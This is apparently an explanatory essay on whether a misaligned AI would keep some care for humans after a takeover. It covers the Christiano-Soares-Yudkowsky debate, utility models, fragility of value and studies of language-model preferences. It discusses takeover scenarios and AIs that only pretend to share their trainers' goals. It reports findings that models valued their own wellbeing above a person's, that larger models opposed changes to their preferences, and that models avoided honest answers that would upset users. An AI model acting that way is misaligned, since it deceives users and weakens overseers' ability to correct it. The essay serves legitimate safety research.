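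An obvious objection is that Christiano picked a question that suits humans, who ask whether other minds are kind because they happen to be kind themselves. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to kill it, however kind or unkind the species was. He agrees that the objection would have worked if he had asked whether AIs would like art. This is a good answer, though humans are still only one example.

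Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as relying on empathy to understand each other, and concluded that other minds were unlikely to follow the same route. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list because he thinks the accidents' effects add up. If ten accidents each have an even chance of happening, 1,023 minds out of 1,024 will have a trace of kindness if any one accident can produce it, but only one in 1,024 will if all ten are needed. Christiano's view seems closer to the truth for a trace of kindness, while Yudkowsky's is more plausible for kindness in its full human form.

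One opposing argument did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, and it might have removed their kindness if it had kept shaping them as they became clever. Training does keep shaping an AI as it becomes clever. But this difference matters only if kindness lowers the AI's score in training, and developers mostly reward AIs for at least appearing kind.

The two sides gave, or attributed to each other, the following figures:

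| Claim | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI would give weak agents less than a trillionth of its resources | about 90% | Christiano, describing Soares and Yudkowsky |
| Evolved aliens would be nice | about 5% | Christiano, describing Yudkowsky |
| Machine learning would produce a nice AI | about 0% | Christiano, describing Yudkowsky |
| A new kind of mind would care in a roughly human way | 50% at first, perhaps 10% after objections, but not 0.1% | Soares, describing Christiano |
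| Whatever caring an AI had would fail to keep people alive | perhaps not above 90% | Soares |
| An AI takeover would kill billions of people | about 50% | Christiano |

Several of these are one person's guess at what someone else believes, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Soares said he hadn't really tried to quantify his own confidence.

### How much care is enough?

Let an agent with one unit of resources give a share $x$ to others and keep the rest. It puts weight $e$ on the others and $1-e$ on itself. If each bit of resources is worth as much as the last, it maximises

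$$U=(1-e)(1-x)+ex$$

Each unit the agent gives to others changes $U$ by $2e-1$, which is negative whenever $e$, its weight on them, is below one half. The agent therefore gives them nothing, whether that weight is a trillionth or 49%.

If each extra bit is worth less than the one before, the result is very different. With logarithms,

$$U=(1-e)\ln(1-x)+e\ln x$$

and setting the derivative $e/x-(1-e)/(1-x)$ to zero gives $x=e$. An agent that puts a billionth of its weight on others now gives them a billionth of everything.

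Survival is a special case, because people need a certain amount to live and more than that doesn't make them any more alive. Suppose the others need a share $c$, and that their living counts as 1 and their dying as 0. The agent's utility for itself still rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Sparing them is worth $(1-e)(1-c)+e$ and killing them is worth $1-e$, so it spares them if

$$e>\frac{c}{1+c}\approx c$$

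In the ore example, the locals' villages stood on a tenth of the ore, so $c$ was 0.1 and the visitor needed an $e$ of about 0.09. People on Earth would take up a much smaller share of what a powerful AI could use. The Earth catches only about $4.5\times10^{-10}$ of the sun's light, so an AI that wanted all the rest would leave people their sunlight if it gave them a weight of a billionth, but not a trillionth. Christiano's view is similar. At a trillionth, he thinks it may matter that storing people's minds would take the AI fewer resources than leaving them alive, but at a billionth he doesn't think anyone has to die.

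An AI that expects to spread through space would compare the Earth with everything it will ever own, which makes $c$ smaller still. Its main loss from sparing the Earth may be a delay in its expansion. One commenter very roughly estimated a delay of a month, since the AI could start with material from the moon, Mercury and the asteroids, and Christiano thought that about right. For an AI that values all times equally and plans for ten billion years, a month is about eight trillionths of the total. But if it values each year 1% less than the one before, a month's delay loses it about 0.08% of the total. Even the millionth that Christiano credits to humans would then be far too little. He notes that an impatient AI could still freeze people and revive them later.

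The danger people pose could also raise $c$. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions that people left alive might build another AI. If leaving them alone added a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything to a rival, the AI would need to give them a weight of at least about a millionth to spare them. It could avoid that risk by taking away their computers, which most people would much prefer to dying.

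### Help that ruins the people it is meant for

Soares accepted that an AI which spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences "in precisely the right way" might well give them an enjoyable future, but he doubted that it would find the right way. If it granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would avoid destroying themselves with them. And if it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it might not let the baby grow up.

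He even doubts that humans are pseudokind. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. An agent can care a little about fish and still do nothing to satisfy their actual preferences, because it would rather spend the same resources on something else.

Christiano replied that most people who want to help somebody will stop if that person hates the help. They respect the person's independence, and don't need to work out what the person would want after a thousand years of thought. Some utilitarians might "help" a species in a way it found as bad as murder, but he thinks they are unusual. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who worries about ruining aliens by giving them power can choose not to give them any.

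Soares answered that he meant a different danger, in which the weaker creatures like each step but still end up somewhere they would have dreaded at the start. Plenty of teenagers have silly philosophies, and some would commit to one forever if they could.

Christiano has the stronger argument about whether people survive. "Don't kill us" is about the simplest and most widely shared preference people have, and an AI that respected preferences in almost any sense would notice it. Humans protect endangered species but do very little to give individual animals what they want. Soares moved somewhat toward Christiano's view, and by the end he thought the argument might support at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI with unintended values would keep people around and warp them into something it preferred. His objection is stronger as a warning about how those people would live.

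### Habryka's doubt about reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the participant who doubted that kindness would survive cosmic levels of optimisation pressure. He thinks an AI might plausibly start out with something like kindness and then lose it by thinking. He expects "agent", "existing" and "preference" to look confused to a mind that understands the world much better than we do, much as Taylor doubts that goals carry over unchanged into new concepts.

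Habryka thinks an AI might come to see human wishes much as we see the spirits that ancient people believed made their crops grow. Somebody from an ancient society might be shocked that we do nothing for those spirits, but we stopped believing they existed, so we don't feel that we have become cruel to them. Habryka himself isn't sure what it means for a rat to want something.

An AI might also decide that the beings alive now deserve no special treatment. If it values human-like minds, it could probably design some that suit its values better than we do. Suppose it can make a new person who is worth 10% more to it than an existing one and needs the same resources. If it cares only about total value, it would replace everyone, as a utilitarian might.

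Christiano thought the same reasoning should apply to humans, and he found the resulting prediction hard to believe. He doesn't think people who reflected for a long time would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed. He can imagine choosing to end his own life to free resources for something better, but he would be consenting to that, and he would probably want to keep alive anyone who didn't consent.

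Another commenter's view of chickens falls between these two. This person hates factory farming and would spend a large part of their own money to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. Someone with these feelings could treat every living chicken well and never breed another. If an AI applied the same policy to humans, they would find it much worse than chickens do, because people care whether humanity continues.

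The most direct reply to Habryka is that an agent with some kindness would steer its own reflection to preserve that kindness. Habryka answered with the example of people who concluded, after reflection, that only pleasure matters. They are happy with that conclusion, but he finds it horrifying.

His answer works best if the values change in small steps. An agent that compares each new version of its values only with the previous one could accept 500 revisions that each preserve 99% of the version before, and end up with 0.7% of the original. If it compares every version with the first, it will notice the drift, as long as it can still apply its old concepts.

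But a mind that barely cares about people will put little effort into protecting that concern. If $e$ is a trillionth, it would spend at most about a trillionth of its resources on preserving its kindness. That might be plenty for a superintelligence with a few galaxies, but it might also be too little to make it pause over a redesign that improved everything else it wanted. So the reply is quite good for agents that are noticeably kind, and much less reassuring for the tiny traces of kindness that Christiano began with.

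### Other small traces

One commenter asked why an AI that could pick up a trillionth part of kindness by accident couldn't also pick up a trillionth part of cruelty. It might enjoy having power over others or watching its enemies suffer. The commenter thought they might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on all these whims at once.

With logarithmic utilities, a trace of kindness and a trace of spite don't cancel out. An agent that gives weight $e$ to people's happiness and $s$ to their misery devotes a share $e$ of its resources to the first and a share $s$ to the second, so some people could live very well while others suffered terribly.

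Christiano replied that he had only been arguing against the idea that AIs would be completely indifferent. He agreed that an AI might have preferences about people that conflicted with what those people wanted. But he thinks spite is much less likely in AIs than in humans, because training wouldn't reward it and any threats an AI learned to make would probably be instrumental. The commenter suggested that developers might produce spite by making AIs compete with each other or by trying to teach them a sense of justice. Christiano's reply gives reasons to think spite is less likely, but the outcome would be just as bad if it did arise.

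### Why a nearly right goal can lose almost everything

Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile underlies much of this disagreement. He argues that a future that doesn't inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing worth having. A mind with all our values except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted our feelings but didn't care what caused them might feel that it was forever making discoveries and helping friends, without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

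Carlsmith says the closest thing to a formal argument for this is a version of Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Two measures of value can match in every ordinary situation but may differ across the far larger range of possibilities that a powerful optimiser searches. The situation that scores highest on the slightly wrong measure may then be no better, by the right measure, than one picked at random.

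A toy example shows when this happens. Suppose a good life needs both pleasure $p$ and variety $v$, and its true value is $\sqrt{pv}$. A hut provides one unit of each, a house two of each, and a large house three of pleasure and 2.5 of variety. All the measures in the table below rank these three homes in the same order. Now give an optimiser ten units of resources to divide between pleasure and variety however it likes:

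| What it maximises | Pleasure | Variety | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{pv}$ | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| $p^{0.6}v^{0.4}$ | 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| $p^{0.99}v^{0.01}$ | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| $0.6p+0.4v$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An optimiser that gets the balance slightly wrong loses about 2% of the value. One that almost ignores variety still achieves a fifth of the value. The optimiser loses everything if it leaves variety out, or if it treats enough pleasure as a substitute for variety. So whether value is fragile depends on the kind of mistake. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific sorts of "slightly different". All of them remove something completely.

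These mistakes could still be likely. In a comment under his essay on the subject, Yudkowsky guessed that evolved aliens would have a high chance of feeling pleasure and pain, a medium chance of getting bored as we do and a low chance of having a sense of humour. For an AI that grew out of self-improving code, he guessed a medium chance of pleasure and pain and a low chance of each of the other two.

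Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to conflate. One is that if somebody else optimises the future very hard for values slightly different from yours, it will be nearly worthless to you. Another is that small differences between two people's minds will lead them to different values after reflection. You should expect to dislike nearly everyone else's ideal future only if both claims are true. He thinks the second is probably false, at least for small variations on one person, and he wouldn't be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great.

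He also gives some exceptions to the first claim. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied by a world full of them. Somebody who mainly wants to prevent suffering might not mind such a world either, because paperclips don't suffer. Sharing power among many agents is less clearly an exception. If one agent fills its part of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins, the result is no better for us than paperclips alone.

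Whether an agent optimises to the extreme also matters. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what these words mean. In ordinary work it might behave almost exactly as its makers intended. It is much harder to predict what it would do with a galaxy, and harder still to predict whether it would use the galaxy to take its odd ideas to the extreme. A commenter under Soares's essay thought a kind mind wouldn't do this, because nice people don't try to be as nice as possible.

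If you take fragility very seriously, you may end up trusting nobody, because other people's values also differ slightly from yours. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes how this kind of reasoning tends towards mistrusting more and more agents, including humans. He takes this as a reason to re-examine its assumptions.

Pseudokindness is one way to avoid this problem, because an agent that gives some weight to what you want doesn't have to share the rest of your values. It needn't know whether variety matters more than pleasure if it leaves you enough resources to decide for yourself. As in the calculation about dividing resources, this works only if the agent's appetite for more resources weakens as it gets richer, or if you need very little.

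### Would a misaligned AI kill everyone?

In September 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* reopened the argument on LessWrong. Several people who replied thought the two sides were picturing different failures. An AI might learn a distorted version of what its trainers wanted, which would probably still include some concern for people. Or it might acquire unrelated goals and only pretend to share its trainers' goals. Christiano's optimism fits the first case, and Yudkowsky's pessimism fits the second. One reply added that the first powerful AIs will probably learn from human writing, which contains a good deal of kindness. Another answered that humans include both Gandhi and Hitler, and that people's concern for those outside their group can easily fall to zero.

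Another reply suggested that competition between AIs would eventually wear away a small amount of care. Direct selection against it should be very weak, since an agent that spends a trillionth of each round's gain on kindness still has over 99.9999999% of its rival's resources after 1,000 rounds. But nothing selects for it either, so copying errors could gradually remove it. Care is more likely to survive if one AI gets far ahead early, or if AIs soon learn to make agreements they can't break.

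A stronger goal could also outweigh a small amount of care. People may spend a millionth of their resources on animals' interests, but they spend much more on meat, cheese and eggs, and farm animals would be safer if people wanted nothing from them. So $c$ must also include whatever the AI could gain by using people for its own purposes.

The most interesting of the later arguments is that humans had to learn how to care for each other well. A medieval person with unlimited power would probably have made life miserable for the people they loved, because they knew so little about how to treat them. Over many generations, people who were cared for badly complained and resisted, and those who cared for them had to do better. An AI too powerful for anyone to resist would not be corrected in this way. It might care about humanity much as people care about a rare animal or an old culture, and preserve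 a version of it that nobody inside would have chosen. One scenario in this reply is that the AI copies people's minds in a moment of bliss and fills the universe with the frozen copies.

Whether an AI has killed everyone depends partly on how we define death. Soares points out that if an AI destroyed people's bodies and later ran simulations from stored scans of their brains, most people he meets would call that death. Someone who counts the simulations as survivors will give a lower probability of extinction than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same events.

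Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill differ widely. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions nearer 50% than 99%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says that large fractions of humanity would probably die but that literal extinction is unlikely, and warns that the subject is very speculative. Another commenter's figures imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That commenter worries less about an AI calculating what it loses by keeping people alive than about one that discovers new physics, finds that its old concepts no longer make sense, and deliberately turns against people.

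Christiano's 50% estimate also comes mainly from risks other than indifference. He thinks people might die in the fighting during a takeover, or because several AIs that each cared a little failed to coordinate, or because keeping humans alive took surprisingly many resources. An AI that cared a little about people could still kill billions of them in any of these ways.

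## Whether agents that care about everyone would agree

Even if all capable minds came to care about everyone, and by more than a trillionth, they could still disagree about how much each being counts. One agent might give a person a million times the weight of a chicken and another might give them equal weight, but both would care about everyone.

### Alice, Bob and two chickens

A writer on LessWrong illustrates this with a universe that contains only two humans, Alice and Bob, and two chickens. Alice and Bob love each other and like all the same things. One of them is about to gain control of the universe and plans to share it out.

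The winner's caring distribution determines how much of the universe each being may use as it wishes, and each being then uses its share according to what it likes. You might believe an annoying neighbour deserves as much say as anyone else and still spend none of your own share on him. You might also spend a little of it on a crystal on your desk, which gets no say because it has no interests.

Suppose Alice and Bob each decide how to divide the universe among two humans and two chickens. Alice thinks a human counts for ten times as much as a chicken. Her weights add up to 22, so she gives each human 10/22 of the universe and each chicken 1/22. Bob cares equally about everything that can suffer, so he gives each of the four a quarter.

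Then they all spend their shares. Alice and Bob each keep 40%, give 40% to the other, spend 10% on their house and divide the last 10% between the chickens, which keep everything they get. If Alice is in charge, she keeps 4/22 and receives 4/22 from Bob, for a total of 8/22. The house gets 1/22 from each of them. Each chicken keeps its original 1/22 and receives another 1/22 from the two humans combined. If Bob is in charge, each human ends up with 8/40, the house with 2/40 and each chicken with 11/40. A selfish Bob would skip the first step and divide the whole universe according to his own likes.

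| Who decides | Each human | House | Each chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, caring about everyone | 36.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Bob, caring about everyone | 20% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Bob, selfish | 40% | 10% | 5% |

Alice gets twice as much from a selfish Bob as from a caring one. She may also prefer the selfish Bob for less selfish reasons, because his division of the universe is much closer to the one she thinks is right. His division allocates about 8% of the universe differently from hers, while the caring Bob's allocates about 37% differently. She would also be horrified that the caring Bob would let a human die to save two chickens.

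This example shows that an agent can be worse off under somebody who cares about everyone than under a selfish friend. It depends on Bob loving Alice, because a selfish stranger would give her nothing. The chickens do far better under the caring Bob. Alice couldn't do much to change this afterwards, because each chicken would still have 26.25% even if she stopped giving them any of her own share.

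### Can anyone settle the weights?

More knowledge wouldn't necessarily bring Alice and Bob together. They agree about everything that will happen under each plan, and still want different plans.

Some of their disagreement could be about facts. Perhaps Alice thinks chickens feel less than humans do, and would change her weights if she learned otherwise. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* tries to measure how intense an animal's best and worst experiences are compared with a human's. It uses evidence on about a hundred traits, such as how animals learn and make decisions, and adjusts for the chance that an animal feels nothing. Its median for chickens is 0.332 of the human range, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869. In the example, using the 5th percentile as each chicken's weight would give it an initial share of 0.1%, and using the 95th would give it 23%.

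Rethink Priorities warns against concluding that one person is worth three chickens, because the figures compare the intensity of feelings at a given moment and don't account for humans' much longer lives. The estimates assume that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. Someone who thinks a human's pain matters more than an equally intense pain in a chicken could accept all the estimates and still side with Alice. The researchers find that view very hard to defend, but a mind can hold it without any false beliefs about what chickens feel. A moral realist would say there is a correct weight that a clever mind could discover.

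Agents would also have to agree on which beings have interests. One simple rule gives an equal say to everything that copies itself. Bacteria would then count, and each cell in a person's body would have as much say as the person. Another rule counts only beings that suffer when they have no say, which probably leaves out bacteria but requires someone to define suffering.

### A compromise between Alice and Bob

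Alice and Bob could hand the universe to a neutral machine that combines their caring distributions, instead of letting one of them win. The obvious method is to let each distribution allocate half the universe. Alice would then give up more for Bob than he does for her, because her distribution allocates 10/22 of its half to him, while his allocates only a quarter of its half to her.

The LessWrong writer looks for a division in which these gifts are equal. If Alice's distribution controls a share $a$ and Bob's controls $b$, then

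$$\frac{10}{22}a=\frac14 b,\qquad a+b=1$$

which gives $a=11/31$ and $b=20/31$. Each human then receives

$$\frac{10}{22}\times\frac{11}{31}+\frac14\times\frac{20}{31}=\frac{220}{682}\approx32.3\%$$

and each chicken receives

$$\frac{1}{22}\times\frac{11}{31}+\frac14\times\frac{20}{31}=\frac{121}{682}\approx17.7\%$$

A human now counts for about 1.8 chickens, whereas Alice wanted ten and Bob wanted one. After everyone has used their share, each human has 25.8% of the universe, each chicken has 21% and the house has 6.5%.

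This method looks fair but rewards negotiators for being less generous to each other. Bob's distribution controls almost two thirds of the universe only because he gives less to Alice than she gives to him. Alice and Bob also decided before compromising that their own views would count equally and the chickens' views wouldn't count at all, which already required a view about who matters.

### Why one selfish member gets everything

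Suppose Alice and Bob let the visitor that wants only ore join them. They are willing to give it a tenth of whatever they control, and they split the rest equally between themselves. The visitor keeps everything it gets. The only division in which everyone gives as much as they receive is now the one where the visitor has the whole universe.

The reason is easiest to see if the sharing happens in rounds. In each round, Alice and Bob pass on a tenth of what they still have and get nothing back. They have 90% of the universe after one round, about 35% after ten and 0.5% after fifty.

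This is a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Here the states are the three members, and the process follows a tiny piece of the universe as they pass it around. The visitor is an *absorbing state*, so a piece that reaches it never leaves. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the example of a drunk man who wanders up and down a street until he reaches his home or a bar, where he stays. If an absorbing state can be reached from every other state, the process ends in one with probability 1. To prove this, choose $m$ so that an absorbing state can be reached from any state within $m$ steps, and let $p$ be the highest probability, over all starting states, of not having reached one after $m$ steps. Since $p$ is less than 1, the probability of not having reached one after $km$ steps is at most $p^k$, which shrinks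 towards zero as $k$ grows.

So the visitor still ends up with everything if Alice gives only to Bob and Bob gives to the visitor. Even if the visitor gives back a thousandth of what it has in each round, the gifts balance only when it owns 99% of the universe.

They could average the three distributions once and stop. If each member had a third of the votes, the visitor would get its own third and a tenth of the other two thirds, or 40% in total. That is much better for the other two than losing everything, but it still rewards the visitor for its selfishness, and somebody has to decide how many votes each member gets.

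Members could instead get votes in proportion to how much they give to others. Alice gives away 12/22 and Bob 3/4, while the visitor gives nothing and gets no vote. But two visitors who cared only about each other would pass this test, because each gives everything away. Together they would absorb the universe as a single selfish visitor would.

The LessWrong writer prefers to start with small groups whose members care about each other, and to merge them into larger groups when the care is mutual. Alice and Bob could give the visitor something without letting it vote. Excluding it from the vote protects them, but agents who care about everyone may then have to refuse some beings a say in how much everyone gets. These would include the chickens if, as the example assumes, they care only about themselves and each other.

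### Better lives or the lives they choose

Even if Alice and Bob agreed on every weight, they might disagree about what caring involves. One might want each being's life to go as well as possible, and the other might want to let beings live as they choose. The LessWrong writer would be happy for a god to plant a forest near their home, but not for the god to write the books they want to write themselves. An agent that cares about the writer has to know which of these wishes to grant.

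This could decide whether the locals survive. A visitor that weighted every being equally and wanted only to maximise total welfare would replace a thousand locals with a welfare of 6 each if their land could support a thousand new beings with a welfare of 9 each. Giving each local more weight would have saved them in the ore example, but it doesn't help here because the new beings get the same increase. Multiplying everyone's weight by ten changes the totals from 9,000 against 6,000 to 90,000 against 60,000.

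In *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith argues that a utilitarian with enough power would, at least in theory, kill everyone too. Our bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, and a strict utilitarian would prefer "hedonium", an imaginary material that produces as much pleasure as possible. Utilitarians can answer that in practice killing people makes the world worse, because nobody can trust an agent that might do it. That gives a human utilitarian a good reason not to kill, but a visitor that no longer needs anyone's trust can ignore it.

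Carlsmith's alternative is to be nice, by which he means giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it. If the locals don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. He also draws on the liberal idea that some areas of people's lives are their own business. He thinks someone who woke up among peaceful aliens that devoted everything they had to paperclips should probably leave the aliens alone, even with the power to take over and make their world more fun.

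To test how far this goes, he imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their gardens. They work harder and coordinate better than everyone else, and they slowly and legally become the most powerful group on Earth. Everyone else will always have plenty of space and nobody will come to harm, but most of the universe will become paperclips.

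A strict welfare maximiser would stop the sect, by force if necessary. Carlsmith thinks the sect's paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different problem from murder. He thinks that competing with the sect for unclaimed galaxies is fair, but that its taste for paperclips doesn't justify violence against it. Both could care about every member of the sect and still disagree about whether to use force.

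Respect for other people's choices has limits too. Carlsmith accepts that outsiders may cross a boundary to stop torture or genocide, and that owning a computer wouldn't give someone the right to torture digital minds on it. He admits that other cases are harder, such as when something becomes somebody's property, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who like staples. He doesn't expect large numbers of agents to converge on this ethic. He also warns that a world where everyone respects boundaries could still contain no love or joy.

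Carlsmith thinks the two approaches can't be combined by trying to satisfy everybody's preferences as fully as possible, partly because a sadist's wish to hurt people would then count in favour of hurting them.

### How much they would agree on

Alice and Bob agree on a lot. Both are vegans, and both would close every factory farm. If an act benefits a person and harms a chicken, Bob opposes it when the harm is greater than the benefit, and Alice opposes it when the harm is more than ten times the benefit. They disagree only when the harm is between one and ten times the benefit. If Alice thought a human counted for a thousand chickens, they would disagree whenever the harm was between one and a thousand times the benefit.

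Agreement is easiest about suffering that benefits nobody. If stopping it takes no resources, any agent that gives the victim's welfare some weight, however small, would prefer that it stopped. If stopping it does take resources, whether agents agree depends on how much weight each gives the victim's welfare. Agents may also disagree about which suffering is pointless. A hermit who chooses to starve himself in the desert may be in a lot of pain. A welfare maximiser might carry him home, while someone who respects his choice might leave him there.

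Forethought compares such agreement to two lists of improvements in order of priority. Both might begin with curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty, and match for a long way down. Eventually the shared items run out, and the next step towards one agent's ideal future may rule out the other's. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* gives the similar example of people who think a great future must keep recognisably human values and people who think it must belong to successors very different from us. Both groups want to prevent obvious AI catastrophes, but they may disagree deeply about what should come afterwards.

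Agents that care about everyone may not need to agree if they can divide the universe. In another of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary ideas of a good life keep the Milky Way, and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies. Each group gets nearly everything it wants, because the first needs only one galaxy. The same kind of deal could protect existing beings from welfare maximisers, provided that someone with bargaining power insists on it, since inhabited planets are a tiny part of the universe.

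Trade helps much less when the agents all want every galaxy. It can still help if one use of a galaxy satisfies several of them, for example a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But Forethought points out that people with similar values may have less to trade than people with very different ones. Two groups that worship different gods can't satisfy each other with a single act of worship, but either could probably make a deal with an environmentalist. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best may have the same problem as the two religious groups.

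Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who cares little about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless someone who cares a lot hands over resources. Alice wouldn't enjoy carrying out such a threat, but she gives a chicken's pain only a tenth of the weight Bob does, so she could threaten him with it far more easily than he could threaten her.

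## What trained AI models show

Alice's and Bob's weights were imaginary, but researchers have tried to measure the weights of real AI systems. Most of this work is on large language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, most of it written by humans. This stage, called *pre-training*, produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, they turn the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that seem helpful and harmless.

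Two capable models might therefore share values because intelligence led them there, as moral realists and Pearce would hope. But their developers also trained them on much of the same text and rewarded them for much the same behaviour. The visitor has read no human text and has no trainers, so we can learn little about its values from the models unless intelligence explains their similarity.

### More capable models have more similar preferences

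Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question in both orders, because a model with no preference may always answer "A". They then scored the outcomes for each model, using a formula for the chance that it picks $x$ over $y$:

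$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu$ is how much the model values an outcome on average, and $\sigma$ is how much that value varies between answers. If two outcomes differ by 1 in $\mu$ and both have a $\sigma$ of 0.5, the model should pick the one with the higher $\mu$ about 92% of the time.

These scores predicted the choices of capable models better than those of weak ones. Weak models more often had circular preferences, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. Different models' scores also became more alike as capability rose.

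But the values weren't impartial. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. An agent can care about everyone and still weight them unequally, but people who expect minds to converge on universal caring rarely mean caring this unequal.

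The exact exchange rates are fragile because a small error in the scores can double them. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve $U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$ to the scores for $N$ lives in group $X$. If two groups have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. If $a$ were 0.2, for example, a gap of 0.46 between the $b$ values would give a rate of ten to one, and a gap of 0.60 would give twenty to one.

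Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models became more alike because they learned from overlapping text. It may seem odd that shared text would make capable models more alike than weak ones, but it should. Suppose the text contains a pattern of values $v$, and each model learns this pattern plus an independent random error $e$. The correlation between two models' values is then

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

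If two models learn the same pattern of values from their training text, with independent errors that vary as much as the pattern does, the correlation between their values is 0.5. The correlation rises to 0.91 if more capable models learn the pattern more accurately, so that the variance of their errors is a tenth as large. Models trained on cruel text would also converge this closely, but on cruelty.

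The same researchers asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had flipped. Larger models were more opposed to losing their strong preferences, which fits the argument that an agent judges changes to its values by the values it already has. But the models were only answering questions, and the researchers don't claim that current models resist retraining.

### The same model in different settings

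Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences barely changed when they translated the questions or added typing errors. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task instead, making five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two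 regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

So these models don't have a single caring distribution the way Alice does. Across settings, they rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, but nearly all human writing reflects the same ranking.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that capable models are as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues found. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes. For each of the 30, a model passed if it chose every better version at least as often as any worse one.

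On average the models passed only 59.5% of comparisons. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 54.1%. Both did better when they reasoned first, but the smaller model still passed more often. Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training text, since people disagree more about religion than about whether extinction is bad.

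A model fails the test if it chooses a better version even slightly less often than a worse one, but it passes if it chooses all seven versions equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%. How often it chose a version changed only slightly from the worst to the best, even though it could pick the better of two versions about 98% of the time. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore be insensitivity to the differences.

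### What models do with a free choice

*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that language models often behave differently from how they say they would. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues therefore had 20 models from ten companies choose tasks and then do them. The models ranked types of question in much the same order, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. They preferred abstract questions to practical ones and avoided questions where an honest answer would upset the person asking.

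When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, another AI model classed 336 of the 400 essays as "contemplative". Memory was the most popular subject. But when the models also had a computer and web search, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

Wang and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, because developers want models that will do tedious work, yet more capable models avoided it more. This is a fair point, but the models could still have picked up these preferences from human text, since people often write essays about memory and complain about tedious work. The researchers had no base models to test, so they couldn't tell which stage of training was responsible.

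These models avoid unwelcome truths, much as the clinic AI that wanted approval kept quiet about a mistake. This behaviour doesn't prove that approval is their goal, but we wouldn't expect it from a model whose main goal was to help.

More capable models had more consistent preferences about the questions (the correlation between capability and circular preferences was −0.67). For work tasks taken from real occupations, this relationship was no longer clear once Wang and colleagues excluded models that tended to choose an option based on whether it came first or second.

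Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it gives better evidence about post-training. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model's answers were much like people's. The assistant rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. Eight assistants from six companies also scored below the human average on all four measures.

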